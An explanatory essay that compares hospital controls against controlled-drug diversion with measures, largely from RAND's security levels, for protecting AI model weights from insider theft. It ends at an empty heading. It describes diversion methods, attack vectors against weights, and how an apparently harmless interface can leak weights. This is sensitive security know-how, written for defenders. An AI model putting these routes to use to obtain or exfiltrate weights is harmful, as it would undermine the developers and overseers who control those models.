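# What hospital drug diversion detection teaches about insider theft of AI model weights

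## Controlled drugs, model weights and the people trusted with them

Drug diversion occurs when someone who handles a controlled drug takes it from its lawful path. In a hospital, that person is usually a nurse, doctor, pharmacist or pharmacy technician. A controlled drug, such as fentanyl or oxycodone, is one whose handling the law restricts because people can abuse it. Hospital staff need access to these drugs because patients need them at all hours, so hospitals guard against diversion by counting stock, matching records, requiring witnesses, locking drugs in cabinets that log every opening, and searching the logs for odd behaviour.

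Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a newer version of the same problem. They need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Some employees have to work with the weights, and one of them could copy the files and leave. Security specialists use "insider" for someone who misuses legitimate access to a place or system, and "exfiltration" for moving data out of an organisation without permission. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts employees as potential insiders, along with contractors who have privileged access.

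*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that insiders worry security teams because they already have working credentials and know the systems, while an outsider must first get through the company's defences. The research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report on protecting weights. They disagreed about a good deal, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

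### The path of a drug through a hospital

A US hospital stocks controlled drugs under a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices*, a 2024 study of hospital pharmacies, cites the DEA as saying that the registrant remains responsible for the drugs at every stage of their use. Someone authorized by the registrant orders the drugs from a wholesaler. When the delivery arrives, pharmacy staff check it against the order and the invoice and add it to a running inventory.

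The guidelines of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP, 2021) give the fullest public account of what happens next. The drug goes first into the pharmacy's vault, where pharmacists and technicians handle it. ASHP recommends a full count there at least monthly. Pharmacy staff may repackage some of the drug or draw it up into syringes. A technician or courier then takes stock to the wards (some hospitals send it by pneumatic tube), and an authorised person there should confirm that it arrived.

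Hospital wards usually keep controlled drugs in a dispensing cabinet, a locked, computer-controlled store that records who took what and when. After a doctor or other prescriber orders a dose, a nurse signs in to the cabinet, removes the drug, gives it to the patient and records the dose in the patient's medication record. The container often holds more than the patient needs. Staff must destroy the remainder, called waste, and record its disposal, normally with a colleague watching. They return unopened doses to stock and put expired ones in a holding area for removal.

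A technician, a pharmacist, a courier and a nurse may all handle a single ampoule of fentanyl, while a buyer, a prescriber and a witness each add to its records. ASHP asks hospitals to separate duties in this way wherever one person's overlapping tasks would make diversion easier. But in operating theatres the same anaesthetist may prescribe, fetch, prepare and give the drug, so ASHP classes them as high-risk areas.

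ASHP lists weak points at every stage. A thief can remove purchase records along with the drugs they describe, swap a drug for a lookalike, chart a dose the patient never received, or take waste that nobody properly watched. Patients suffer untreated pain as a result, and sometimes infections from contaminated needles. In nearly all of these cases, the thief has to falsify or remove a record to hide a mismatch between the drug and the paperwork.

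### The path of weights through a company

Weights are created in a data centre, where a cluster of specialised chips adjusts them repeatedly during training. The engineers who run the training job need access to it and to the copies of the weights it saves along the way. When training ends, the company stores the finished weights, and copies go from there to other places. RAND distinguishes four settings besides training in which a company has to protect them.

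- Research on the trained model. Researchers adjust the weights further (fine-tuning), look for faults, or study how the model works inside. Popular software for debugging and for that last kind of study, known as interpretability, gives its user the full weights.
- Internal use. Staff across the company put questions to the model. They need its answers and have no need of the files.
- The public service. Customers send text to servers that hold the weights and get text back. The engineers who keep those servers running are much closer to the weights than any customer.
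- On-premises use, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. The circle of trusted people then extends beyond the company's own payroll.

RAND warned in 2024 that a company's internal network might contain several untracked copies of its model weights, for instance because researchers had moved weights to a separate server to work on them. Thiergart, co-leader of an industry task force on protecting weights, said in the talk *Security* (2025) that weights sometimes sat on researchers' laptops too, and expected companies to pull such copies back into the data centres.

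A vial leaves the vault when it goes to the ward, but each step on the weights' path makes a new copy and leaves the old one in place, so weights that have reached the public servers are also still in storage and on the research machines. This difference matters for almost every control. But while a patient has to receive the drug itself, nearly everyone who benefits from a model can do so without access to its weights. RAND likewise observes that most uses don't require flexible read access to the full set of weights. Weights are also easier to gather in one place than a company's research know-how, which, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

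An AI company cannot simply lock its weights away. A model computes its answers with its weights, so a company that sells answers around the clock has to keep the weights loaded on machines that are connected, at least indirectly, to the internet. It also has to let researchers improve the model. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartments typical of US government secrecy programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers would refuse to move to the desert to work beside the data centres. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. Better software can narrow that disagreement by letting people work with a model through an interface that makes copying difficult, though somebody still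 has to build and maintain the interface.

A thief who gets a copy avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the potential commercial value of weights in the billions. The thief also escapes the monitoring of requests that lets a company cut off customers who misuse its model. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can retrain it to comply.

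The company also cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. Someone who diverts drugs to feed an addiction has to keep stealing because each dose is gone once used, whereas someone who steals weights needs only one complete copy.

### How common diversion is

Nobody knows, and the published figures are easy to misread because they measure two different things.

One is misuse of alcohol or drugs, which ASHP estimates affects 10 to 15 per cent of health workers at some point in their careers, about the same as the general population. Clark, Fera and Fortier (2022) revised the society's guidelines, *ASHP Guidelines on Preventing Diversion of Controlled Substances*, and McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, reported that the figure is still "up to 15%". *The opioid‐impaired provider*, a 2020 paper on addicted clinicians, gives a similar range of 8 to 15 per cent for substance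 use disorders among US health professionals, or 1.3 to 2.3 million people.

Misuse figures don't measure diversion, because they include a surgeon who drinks at home and may miss a technician who steals tablets only to sell them. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals* (Cu, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) quotes a prevalence of 1 to 8 per cent for diversion and notes that events are underreported, but it doesn't specify which workers or what period the range covers. It cites a 2018 comparison of pharmacists, interns and technicians in pharmacies, so the range may be a poor guide to diversion by ward nurses or anaesthetists.

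Other figures are higher. *Controlled Substance Waste*, a 2022 review, repeats an estimate that 10 per cent or more of health professionals have diverted controlled drugs, though it also says the true extent is unknown. That figure is close to the misuse estimates, so someone in the chain of citations may have swapped one measure for the other, but this is only a guess. When Cu and colleagues surveyed clinicians at one San Francisco hospital, the median guess for diversion nationally was about 25 per cent. Only 28 people answered, and their replies are better evidence of their distrust of the system than of the actual amount of theft.

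A hospital can count only the diversion it notices, and skilled diverters leave records that look normal. *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics* (Knight, May and colleagues, 2022) describes theft from healthcare facilities as frequent but often undetected. A hospital that reports no cases may have had none or may have missed them, and no one can tell which from its own statistics.

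### Three families of control

Hospital methods fall roughly into three groups. For each, it is useful to ask which fact about drugs makes the method work and whether that fact is also true of weights.

Reconciliation means checking that independent records of the same material agree. In an operating theatre, for example, the pharmacy compares the amount it dispensed with the amounts the anaesthetist recorded as given, wasted and returned. If 100 micrograms of fentanyl went out and the other entries add up to 80, someone has to explain the missing 20. This works because a drug is a physical quantity, so any amount stolen can't also be given to a patient or returned. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original intact, so there is no such gap to find.

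Dispensing controls include cabinet locks and logins that limit who can obtain the drug, small packages that limit how much they can take, and a rule that a second person must witness the disposal of any unused drug. These controls work because the drug comes in measured amounts through a few guarded points. Whether model weights have any equivalent depends on how a company stores them and what can leave through its interfaces.

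Anomaly detection means flagging behaviour that differs from a person's own past or from their peers. A nurse who withdraws far more oxycodone than colleagues on the same ward, with similar patients, deserves a closer look. The method needs a good record of ordinary behaviour and a theft that changes that behaviour, preferably more than once, because one unusual work shift can have many innocent explanations.

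A flag only raises a suspicion, and three quantities determine how likely that suspicion is to be correct. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags. Specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. The base rate is how common real cases are among the people tested. In an invented example, an employer runs a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity on 10,000 employees.

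| Base rate | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent (800 thieves) | 720 | 460 | 61 per cent |
| 1 per cent (100 thieves) | 90 | 495 | 15 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent (10 thieves) | 9 | about 500 | under 2 per cent |

The test is the same in every row. The first two rows are the ends of the range that Cu and colleagues quote, so a hospital that doesn't know where it falls in that range also doesn't know whether most of the people it flags are thieves or innocent. Using career-long estimates as base rates makes matters worse, because a search of this month's records can find only people who are diverting this month.

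AI companies probably belong in the bottom row or below it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model. Undetected thefts would be missing from that count, as they are from a hospital's. But if would-be weight thieves are nearly as rare as the public record suggests, even a very good test would flag mostly innocent staff. The company would still have to investigate them, because one missed thief could take all the weights.

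## How a hospital dispensing cabinet accounts for every dose

A ward's dispensing cabinet supplies many of the records that pharmacists later reconcile. It can show who opened a drawer and how many vials should be left in it, but not what happened to the drug after the nurse walked away, so hospitals have to find that out in other ways.

### One withdrawal, from login to waste

Suppose a doctor orders 1 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid painkiller, for a patient recovering from surgery. The ward's cabinet holds 12 vials of it, each containing 2 mg.

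The nurse signs in with a fingerprint or a password and selects the patient and the drug on a screen. A pharmacist has normally reviewed the order by then, but cabinets also have an override function, intended mainly for emergencies, that releases a drug before the review. Staff may also use it when there is no emergency. Zheng, Lichtner and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of introducing automated dispensing cabinets, barcode medication administration*, report that nurses at one US medical centre used the override to take out opioids in 24.5 per cent of retrievals over eight months.

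The cabinet then unlocks only the drawer that holds the chosen drug. *Automatic dispensing cabinets and governance of controlled drugs* (Lichtner, Prgomet and colleagues, 2021) studied a cabinet at a children's hospital in Sydney, about three months after the intensive-care unit began to use it. Its drawers for controlled drugs opened only after two authorised staff gave their fingerprints. The cabinet logged the date, time, both staff, patient, prescriber and drug. With the unit's old safe, a nurse had to write all this in a paper register and could put it off or forget.

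Before closing the drawer, the nurse counts the remaining vials and types in the number, which should be 11. This is a blind count because the screen doesn't show the expected number. If the nurse types 10, the cabinet prompts the nurse to recount, and if the answer is still 10, it logs a discrepancy. When the Sydney nurses counted drugs in the safe, they could see the recorded balance, which Lichtner and colleagues thought might have influenced the result. One nurse felt that with the cabinet "people actually check more than just writing the book up".

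A blind count mainly checks the last person who opened the drawer. A nurse who takes two vials and records one can also type a false count, but the next person to open the drawer will find a vial missing. The pharmacy can then look up who has opened that drawer, usually a short list, and question those people instead of the whole shift. However, the list is accurate only if everyone uses their own login. In Sydney, the researchers saw a nurse use the cabinet while a colleague was still signed in.

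Hospitals also have rules for handling a drug after it leaves the cabinet. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Best Practices for Handling Controlled Substances* tells staff to take a drug out just before the patient needs it and to keep hold of it until they have given, wasted or returned it. They must do this for all of one patient's drugs before taking out any for the next. Otherwise the cabinet can record a drug under the wrong patient. A US study in the review by Zheng and colleagues found staff taking out drugs for later patients while still logged in to the first patient's record.

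At the bedside, the nurse may scan barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband before recording the dose. A scan is good evidence that the vial and the patient were in the same place, but it doesn't show that the patient received the drug.

The vial still holds 1 mg. The nurse destroys it in front of a colleague, who is meant to watch but doesn't always, and enters the amount. Staff in the Sydney unit recorded waste for 64 per cent of the 2,632 controlled drugs they took out over about three months, probably because children need small doses. They entered the waste while taking the drug out in 81 per cent of those cases, and later in the remaining 320 or so.

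The position of the cabinet affects how long staff carry leftover drugs. After one hospital placed a new cabinet more centrally, in the surgical recovery unit, trainee anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists spent less time carrying leftover drugs after an operation, according to *Pyxis Proximity Improves Narcotic Waste Compliance Among Anesthesia Personnel*. The change among senior anaesthetists was not statistically significant.

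Returning an unopened vial was harder with the Sydney cabinet than with a paper register, and staff had to devise a workaround. The cabinet also couldn't hold multidose bottles of liquid, patients' own drugs or drugs awaiting destruction, so the unit kept a safe and a paper register beside it.

### The dose balance

For this vial, reconciliation comes down to one line of arithmetic:

Amount taken out = amount given + amount wasted + amount returned + amount unexplained

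The unexplained amount is the recorded amount taken from the cabinet minus the recorded amounts given, wasted and returned. In the example, 2 mg = 1 mg given + 1 mg wasted + 0 mg returned + 0 mg unexplained.

The blind count compares the whole vials in the drawer with the cabinet's log, while the dose balance tracks the milligrams after a vial leaves the drawer. A hospital needs both, because the drawer's count stays correct when a nurse signs out a vial properly and then keeps it.

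The balance has a serious gap of its own, which shows up when the same vial meets four different fates.

| What really happened | Recorded as given | Recorded as wasted | Recorded as returned | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient got 1 mg and the nurse destroyed 1 mg | 1 mg | 1 mg | 0 mg | 0 mg |
| The patient got 1 mg and nobody recorded the rest | 1 mg | 0 mg | 0 mg | 1 mg |
| The patient got 1 mg and the nurse kept the rest | 1 mg | 1 mg | 0 mg | 0 mg |
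| The patient got nothing, and the nurse kept 1 mg and destroyed 1 mg | 1 mg | 1 mg | 0 mg | 0 mg |

The only row with a gap is the one that may be an honest mistake. Both thefts produce the same records as correct care. The arithmetic compares entries with one another, and one person makes most of them, so a false record of a dose given balances as well as a true one.

Honest mistakes produce many gaps. Vigoda, Gencorelli and Lubarsky (2007) compared cabinet records with records of drugs given in 11,603 cases at a large US academic hospital. Zheng and colleagues report that in 547 of those cases staff hadn't recorded waste in the cabinet and accounted for it later on a form, and in 169 they had entered the wrong amount of waste. In 289 they had given a drug without documenting it, and in 222 they had recorded more than the patient received. If no case had more than one of these faults, about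 one case in ten had a fault. A hospital that treated every one as a suspected theft would mostly be investigating poor paperwork.

Liquids are harder to account for. When a nurse draws a dose from a bottle, the empty space in the syringe takes up another 0.2 to 0.4 mL, according to Lichtner and colleagues. After 50 doses the bottle is 10 to 20 mL short even if nobody has stolen anything, and a shortfall of that size could easily hide a small theft. The registers for the Sydney unit's safe showed 54 discrepancies in six months, more often in multidose liquids than in single doses. Computers also cause discrepancies. In *Exploring the Benefits, Barriers and Improvement Opportunities in Implementing Automated Dispensing Cabinets*, a 2025 interview study, one participant described refilling a cabinet whose new stock never registered in a second system.

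Staff can explain an innocent discrepancy most easily while they still remember the patient. When Epstein and colleagues (2016) matched cabinet transactions with anaesthesia records in near real time, the rate of discrepancies fell. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025) include that study in their review of 54 papers on cabinets, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*. Resolving innocent discrepancies quickly makes the remaining ones more suspicious, but it doesn't help detect the two thefts in the table that leave no discrepancy.

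### Evidence the thief doesn't write

A hospital needs independent evidence to check an entry that a nurse may have made up. For a dose recorded as given, the obvious source is the patient.

ASHP asks nurse managers to interview randomly chosen patients about whether they received their pain medicine and whether it worked, and to compare the answers with the nurse's notes and the medication record. Reviewers should also compare the amount one nurse records with what colleagues give the same patient on later shifts. Suppose the record shows four doses every night and one every day, although the patient's condition hasn't changed. If the patient also remembers lying awake in pain, the night nurse's entries need a closer look.

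Neither answer proves theft, since pain varies and patients forget. But a pattern can help locate the problem. When patients report poor relief only after one nurse's doses, the nurse is the most likely explanation. When every nurse's doses seem too weak, ASHP wants the pharmacy to examine the product, because somebody may have tampered with it or packed the wrong drug.

Interviews can't reveal diversion from patients under anaesthesia, who feel nothing at the time, or from babies in intensive care, who can't describe what they received. ASHP lists patients' awareness among the factors a hospital should consider when deciding which areas carry a high risk of diversion. Theft of model weights has no counterpart to the patient who notices a missing dose, because a model answers its users exactly as before after its weights are copied.

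Entries for waste need a different test, since the patient knows nothing about the leftover drug. A laboratory can measure what is in a returned syringe. If a syringe labelled as holding 1 mg of the drug contains only salt water, the balance was false even if the amounts added up. Where state and federal rules permit, ASHP recommends random tests of waste from all high-risk or high-volume areas, such as operating theatres and the pharmacy's sterile preparation room. It also asks for an unbroken record of who held each syringe on the way to the laboratory, since otherwise a suspect could blame somebody else for the switch.

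Testing a random sample of returned syringes can still work well against repeated theft. If a hospital tests 5 per cent of them, a nurse who swaps the contents of one syringe has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and a nurse who does it 20 times has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Random checks at the same rate would work less well for model weights, because a thief who needs only one copy would have only a 5 per cent chance of being caught.

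Once a nurse squirts leftover drug into a waste container on the ward, the laboratory can't test it, even if a witness watched. Hospitals that want to test waste therefore have to send it back to the pharmacy, which takes more work. *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste* reports that staff in China must return all opioid ampoules to the pharmacy and often record the disposal on video. An empty ampoule shows that somebody opened it, but not where the drug went.

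Few hospitals seem to do much testing. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices* reports that audits of waste for accuracy are rare. Of the single hospitals in that survey, 91.7 per cent had a process to inspect returned drugs for tampering, but only 36.1 per cent covered the signs of tampering in annual training. An inspector who can't recognise a resealed vial may well put it back on the shelf.

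### When to count and how soon to explain a gap

Each count limits how long a loss can go unnoticed, and with it the number of people who could be responsible. The 2016 text of ASHP's guidelines sets these intervals:

| What staff count or compare | How often |
|---|---|
| Stock in a cabinet drawer, by blind count | Each time someone opens it |
| All controlled drugs in the cabinet | Weekly |
| Controlled drugs stored outside cabinets | Each change of shift, by two people |
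| Cabinet reports against medication records | At least monthly |
| The pharmacy's vault | At least monthly |
| All controlled drugs, under DEA rules | Every two years |

Places with the longest gaps between counts sometimes hold more drug than places counted more often. *Impact of an enterprise controlled substance management system* (Mohundro, Greene and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 3,000 vault withdrawals in 30 days at the larger of the two hospitals it studied. If that vault were checked only once a month, a pharmacist who found a shortage would have to go through all of those withdrawals.

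ASHP's 2022 revised guidelines seem to have relaxed the weekly count. McCanna and Still, in *What Does ASHP's Revised Drug Diversion Guidelines Mean for Your Hospital?*, written for a company that sells diversion-monitoring software, report that hospitals can count cabinet stock once a week "unless verified by blind count". On that reading, a drawer that nurses open and count every day needs no separate weekly count, but an untouched drawer still does.

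The revision also aims to reduce the waste that staff have to account for. It recommends single-dose packages and advises against multidose vials, Ariel Clark reports in *ASHP releases drug diversion prevention measures for health systems*. If hydromorphone came in 1 mg packages, the nurse in the example would have nothing to waste and would not need a witness.

Counting the inventory can't reveal the theft of a delivery that was never added to it, and the thief may have removed the invoice and receipt too. ASHP therefore asks pharmacies to compare their invoices with the wholesaler's statements or purchase histories. The thief can't alter those records, so they still show the purchase. An AI company could apply the same principle by keeping its record of file transfers where the engineers who make the transfers can't edit it.

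When a count turns up a gap, ASHP recommends that staff tell the supervisor and resolve it as soon as possible, preferably by the end of the shift. The supervisor then reviews the explanation, because "resolved" may only mean that someone entered some text. If staff can't explain the gap, they report it to the pharmacy at once, and pharmacy and ward leaders have 24 to 72 hours to resolve it together. A pharmacist has to oversee the inquiry even if a technician does much of the work. ASHP tells hospitals to treat any gap that remains as possible diversion and investigate it with a team that includes people from outside the ward. The hospital may also have to report it to the authorities.

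The Sydney unit mostly met the first of these deadlines. At ten each morning, its manager received a list of discrepancies from the previous 24 hours. The cabinet's log shows that staff took between 30 seconds and 21 hours to clear them. Staff usually entered "error" as the reason, which may well have been true but gave a reviewer nothing to check.

Actual practice in the United States is uneven. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices*, written entirely by employees of the cabinet manufacturer Becton Dickinson (BD), analyses 66 of the replies to a questionnaire sent to 482 members of a diversion-prevention association in May 2024. Among single hospitals, 55.6 per cent compared invoices with purchase orders daily and 5.6 per cent never did. Only 52.8 per cent worked with their wholesaler to validate orders, so nearly half may lack the outside record that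 would expose a missing invoice. Only 36.1 per cent had a witness check the restocking of cabinets. Most respondents used blind counts. People who join such an association and finish the survey probably take diversion more seriously than most, so hospitals in general may do worse.

### Whether cabinets reduce diversion

Researchers have fairly good evidence that cabinets improve records but much less that they reduce theft. Cu and colleagues call the evidence on theft limited.

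The Sydney study is the closest look at a cabinet in use. One researcher spent about 54 hours over 14 days in the unit's medication room and timed the work for 42 of those hours. The team also interviewed 19 nurses, three pharmacy staff and a manager, and reviewed 171 incident reports, the cabinet's log and more than 1,200 pages of the unit's old registers, where about 5 per cent of doses had corrections or inaccurate amounts. Lichtner and colleagues found that the main benefits were automatic records, blind counts and remote monitoring. But they didn't measure diversion, and they couldn't observe the unit before the cabinet arrived.

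The withdrawal times are a reason not to rely on staff opinion. The 41 cabinet withdrawals that the researcher timed took six minutes on average, including preparation, while 25 withdrawals from the safe took about four, although nurses thought the cabinet was quicker. The samples were small and the drugs differed, so the cabinet may not really be slower. But these figures don't support the nurses' impression that it saved time, and they wouldn't support an impression that theft had fallen either.

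Zheng and colleagues searched eight databases for studies of three hospital technologies and their effects on controlled drugs. They found 16 studies, 11 of them about cabinets. Only four of the 16 focused on controlled drugs, and none of the quantitative studies had a control group.

The most impressive results in their review come from a surgical unit in Milan, where Portelli and colleagues (2018) compared eight months before the cabinet with eight months after it, with about 3,400 drug movements in each period. Corrections to the drug register fell from 232 to 10, and errors in loading and unloading fell from 90 to none. The time nurses spent compiling and correcting the register fell from 36 hours a month to two. These are large gains in accuracy, but a register is also easier to keep tidy when a machine fills in most of it, and a thief's false entries would look tidy too.

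A hospital with better records also needs somebody to read them. Balka and colleagues (2007), whose work Zheng and colleagues include, studied a Canadian hospital that stopped counting controlled drugs by hand at the end of each shift once it had cabinets. This also ended the conversation that used to follow the count. The pharmacy was too short of staff to deal with the cabinets' discrepancy reports, so discrepancies could go unaddressed for days. A unit manager recalled that staff had been careful about resolving them before the change, but "now they just adjust the numbers on the machine".

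The 2024 study by Mohundro and colleagues, sometimes cited for the benefits of automation, examined only an upgrade at two Louisiana hospitals that already had cabinets and diversion-monitoring software. The hospitals added new vaults, a central server and stock-management software, all made by BD, which employed three of the study's seven authors. The team compared 30 days in spring 2022 with 91 days in summer and autumn 2023, adjusting the totals for the difference in length.

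The stockout rate fell from 0.9 to 0.26 per cent at the larger hospital and from 0.7 to 0.12 per cent at the smaller, and fewer drugs expired. The average time spent on a discrepancy fell from 10 minutes to 5.3 at the larger hospital and from 53.5 minutes to 3.3 at the smaller. These averages rest on very few cases, because the vaults had only one to three discrepancies a month. The study didn't measure theft, and it doesn't show whether inquiries got shorter because staff found the answer faster or because they stopped looking sooner.

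Lichtner and colleagues cite a more direct finding in favour of cabinets, by Hendarto and colleagues (2019), who linked similar technology with fewer misappropriations of medicines in an emergency department. An association in one department is limited evidence. Jung and colleagues found that only about one in ten of the 54 papers they reviewed dealt with the control of such drugs. They repeat the conclusion that cabinets alone don't prevent diversion, but they take it from Zheng and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

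A comparison of reported thefts before and after a hospital installs a cabinet would be hard to interpret, because the cabinet may deter some thieves while its log helps the hospital catch others who would have gone unnoticed. The hospital could prevent half of its thefts and still report more than before.

Epstein and colleagues (2011), cited in the review by Zheng and colleagues, describe a US clinician who exploited a weakness in a dispensing cabinet's software to divert up to 60 mg of morphine a day, which the records showed as waste. The cabinet neither deterred the clinician nor stopped the withdrawals, but its transaction log held evidence of them. Investigators later audited the log, found the pattern and ended the thefts.

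## RAND's security levels and restricted access to model weights

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights describes controls much like those of a hospital dispensing cabinet. A company can keep the weights in a few guarded places, limit who has access to them, and let most staff use a model without holding its files. RAND offered these measures to security teams and policymakers as a rough benchmark, and warned that they were not a complete standard or a set of compliance rules.

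### How someone could take weights

RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, ways for a thief to reach the weights or get closer to them, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer break-ins: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a less protected copy. The other five are eavesdropping on hard-to-reach networks, physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, attacks specific to AI, and "human intelligence", which means recruiting, planting or threatening people. Insiders can help with many of these, not only human intelligence.

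RAND's experts estimated how likely each attack would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. They put the chance of success for bribery, persuasion and extortion at no more than 20 per cent for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, 60 to 80 per cent for the group that includes crime syndicates and industrial spies, and above 80 per cent for the most capable states. They judged that planting a trained candidate in the company would be much harder for a crime syndicate, at 20 per cent or less, but not for those states. Success here means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights. The figures are pooled opinion, not measured frequencies, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

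Recruiters can also lie about who they are. RAND points out that they can tailor the story to the employee, for example by telling someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a theft would slow it down. Hospital staff who divert drugs usually want the drug or the money, so a hospital can look for signs of addiction or debt. Those signs would be little help in finding an engineer who believed the theft was right.

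### Five levels of protection

RAND matched its five security levels to five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that restrain insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, logs that nobody can edit, control of stray copies |
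| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Caps on the number of people with access, narrow interfaces, background checks, monitoring |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, confidential computing, closer vetting |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated storage, no working alone, no spare keys |

RAND's SL2 does not cover theft by a company's own employees, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached that level. RAND first includes insiders at SL3, alongside crime syndicates, because defending against either takes a similar investment.

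At SL3 the company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to weights or sensitive systems every six months. It tells staff that it monitors how they use the weights, hoping to deter theft, and teaches them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US defence study which found that colleagues of convicted employees had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. Colleagues are therefore a useful source of warnings, but in most cases they noticed nothing or what they noticed wasn't recorded. The company also hires outside experts to attempt a theft using real employee credentials.

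SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and a reliability programme modelled on the one for US personnel who handle nuclear weapons. A one-way link sends the access logs to a separate network, out of a thief's reach, like a wholesaler's record of a hospital's purchases. Changes to the software that protects the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that someone who has taken over several colleagues' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

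All this rests on expert judgement. A hospital can count discrepancies before and after it installs a cabinet, but too few thefts of weights are known to show whether SL3 stops more of them than SL2. RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

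### The parts of a cabinet for weights

A hospital puts most of a ward's controlled drugs in one cabinet because staff can watch one cabinet more easily than a dozen cupboards. RAND applies the same reasoning to copies of model weights. At SL2, a company keeps them on encrypted servers and off laptops. At SL3, it has only a few centrally managed copies, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers can't make another for convenience. Any new copy, say for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

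Since counting can't reveal unauthorised copies, the company has to prevent them or regularly search its network for them. RAND accepts either at SL2. Searching should work well against careless researchers but will rarely catch a thief, whose copy has probably left the network. At SL3 the company might also leave a fake copy on a poorly protected server and raise an alarm if anyone opens it, though many experts believe such traps are ineffective.

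RAND's security levels limit who can access model weights, much as hospital drug cabinets open only for staff with an authorised login. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. Permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

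Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal them in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is 63 per cent with 1,000 such people, about 10 per cent with 100, and about 2 per cent with 20. Restricting access would reduce the risk less against a foreign intelligence service, which could concentrate its efforts on the 20 people left.

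A shorter access list is easier to accept if everyone else can still do their work. For this, RAND relies on narrow interfaces, which let people perform certain operations on a model without reading its weights, much as the drug cabinet unlocks one drawer at a time. RAND describes three arrangements.

- **Approved functions.** Researchers can use only functions that the security team has judged difficult to abuse. Someone who wants answers from the model sends in text and gets text back. Fine-tuning needs more, because training runs an input through the model, measures the error in the output and works backwards to find out how to reduce it. RAND suggests one function for the forward run and one for the backward run. The researcher sees the results of both, but the weights stay on the server.
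- **Free code, limited output.** Researchers run any code they like on a secure server that caps the total amount of data they can take out.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. They can leave with only what they remember or write on paper. This suits the most demanding work but costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

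Approved functions need careful checking because one that looks harmless can leak the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight. Each use reveals almost nothing, so someone could extract the whole model by using it enough times. A drug cabinet would have the same flaw if it released one tablet at a time without tracking the total.

Narrow interfaces restrict researchers but don't by themselves restrict the people who run the servers. A company can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to calculate with them, and an administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing the weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. Similarly, a drug cabinet's locked drawers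 let a technician repair the screen without having access to the fentanyl.

RAND sets several conditions for using confidential computing at SL4. The protected area must create the encryption key itself and never release it. It must run only code that the company has specified, audited and signed, and that code must return only the model's response. The hardware must also resist physical attack, which confidential computing hardware for AI chips didn't do in 2024. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technique was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for everyday use.

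Under those conditions, the engineers who run the servers could keep a model working without being able to read its weights. The company would still have to trust the people who write and approve the signed code, and RAND wants at least two of them to agree to any change. Even honest programmers can leave a flaw in the signed code, which could help someone steal weights just as the flaw in a cabinet's software helped the clinician divert morphine.

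Hospital drug cabinets commonly have an emergency override, but RAND's strictest level, SL5, doesn't allow one. Nobody can recover a lost key to the weights, and engineers may not connect an outside device to repair a critical fault, even if the service is down. A hospital couldn't work under such rules, but an AI company probably could as long as nobody's life depended on its model being available, though it would lose income and anger customers.

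### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

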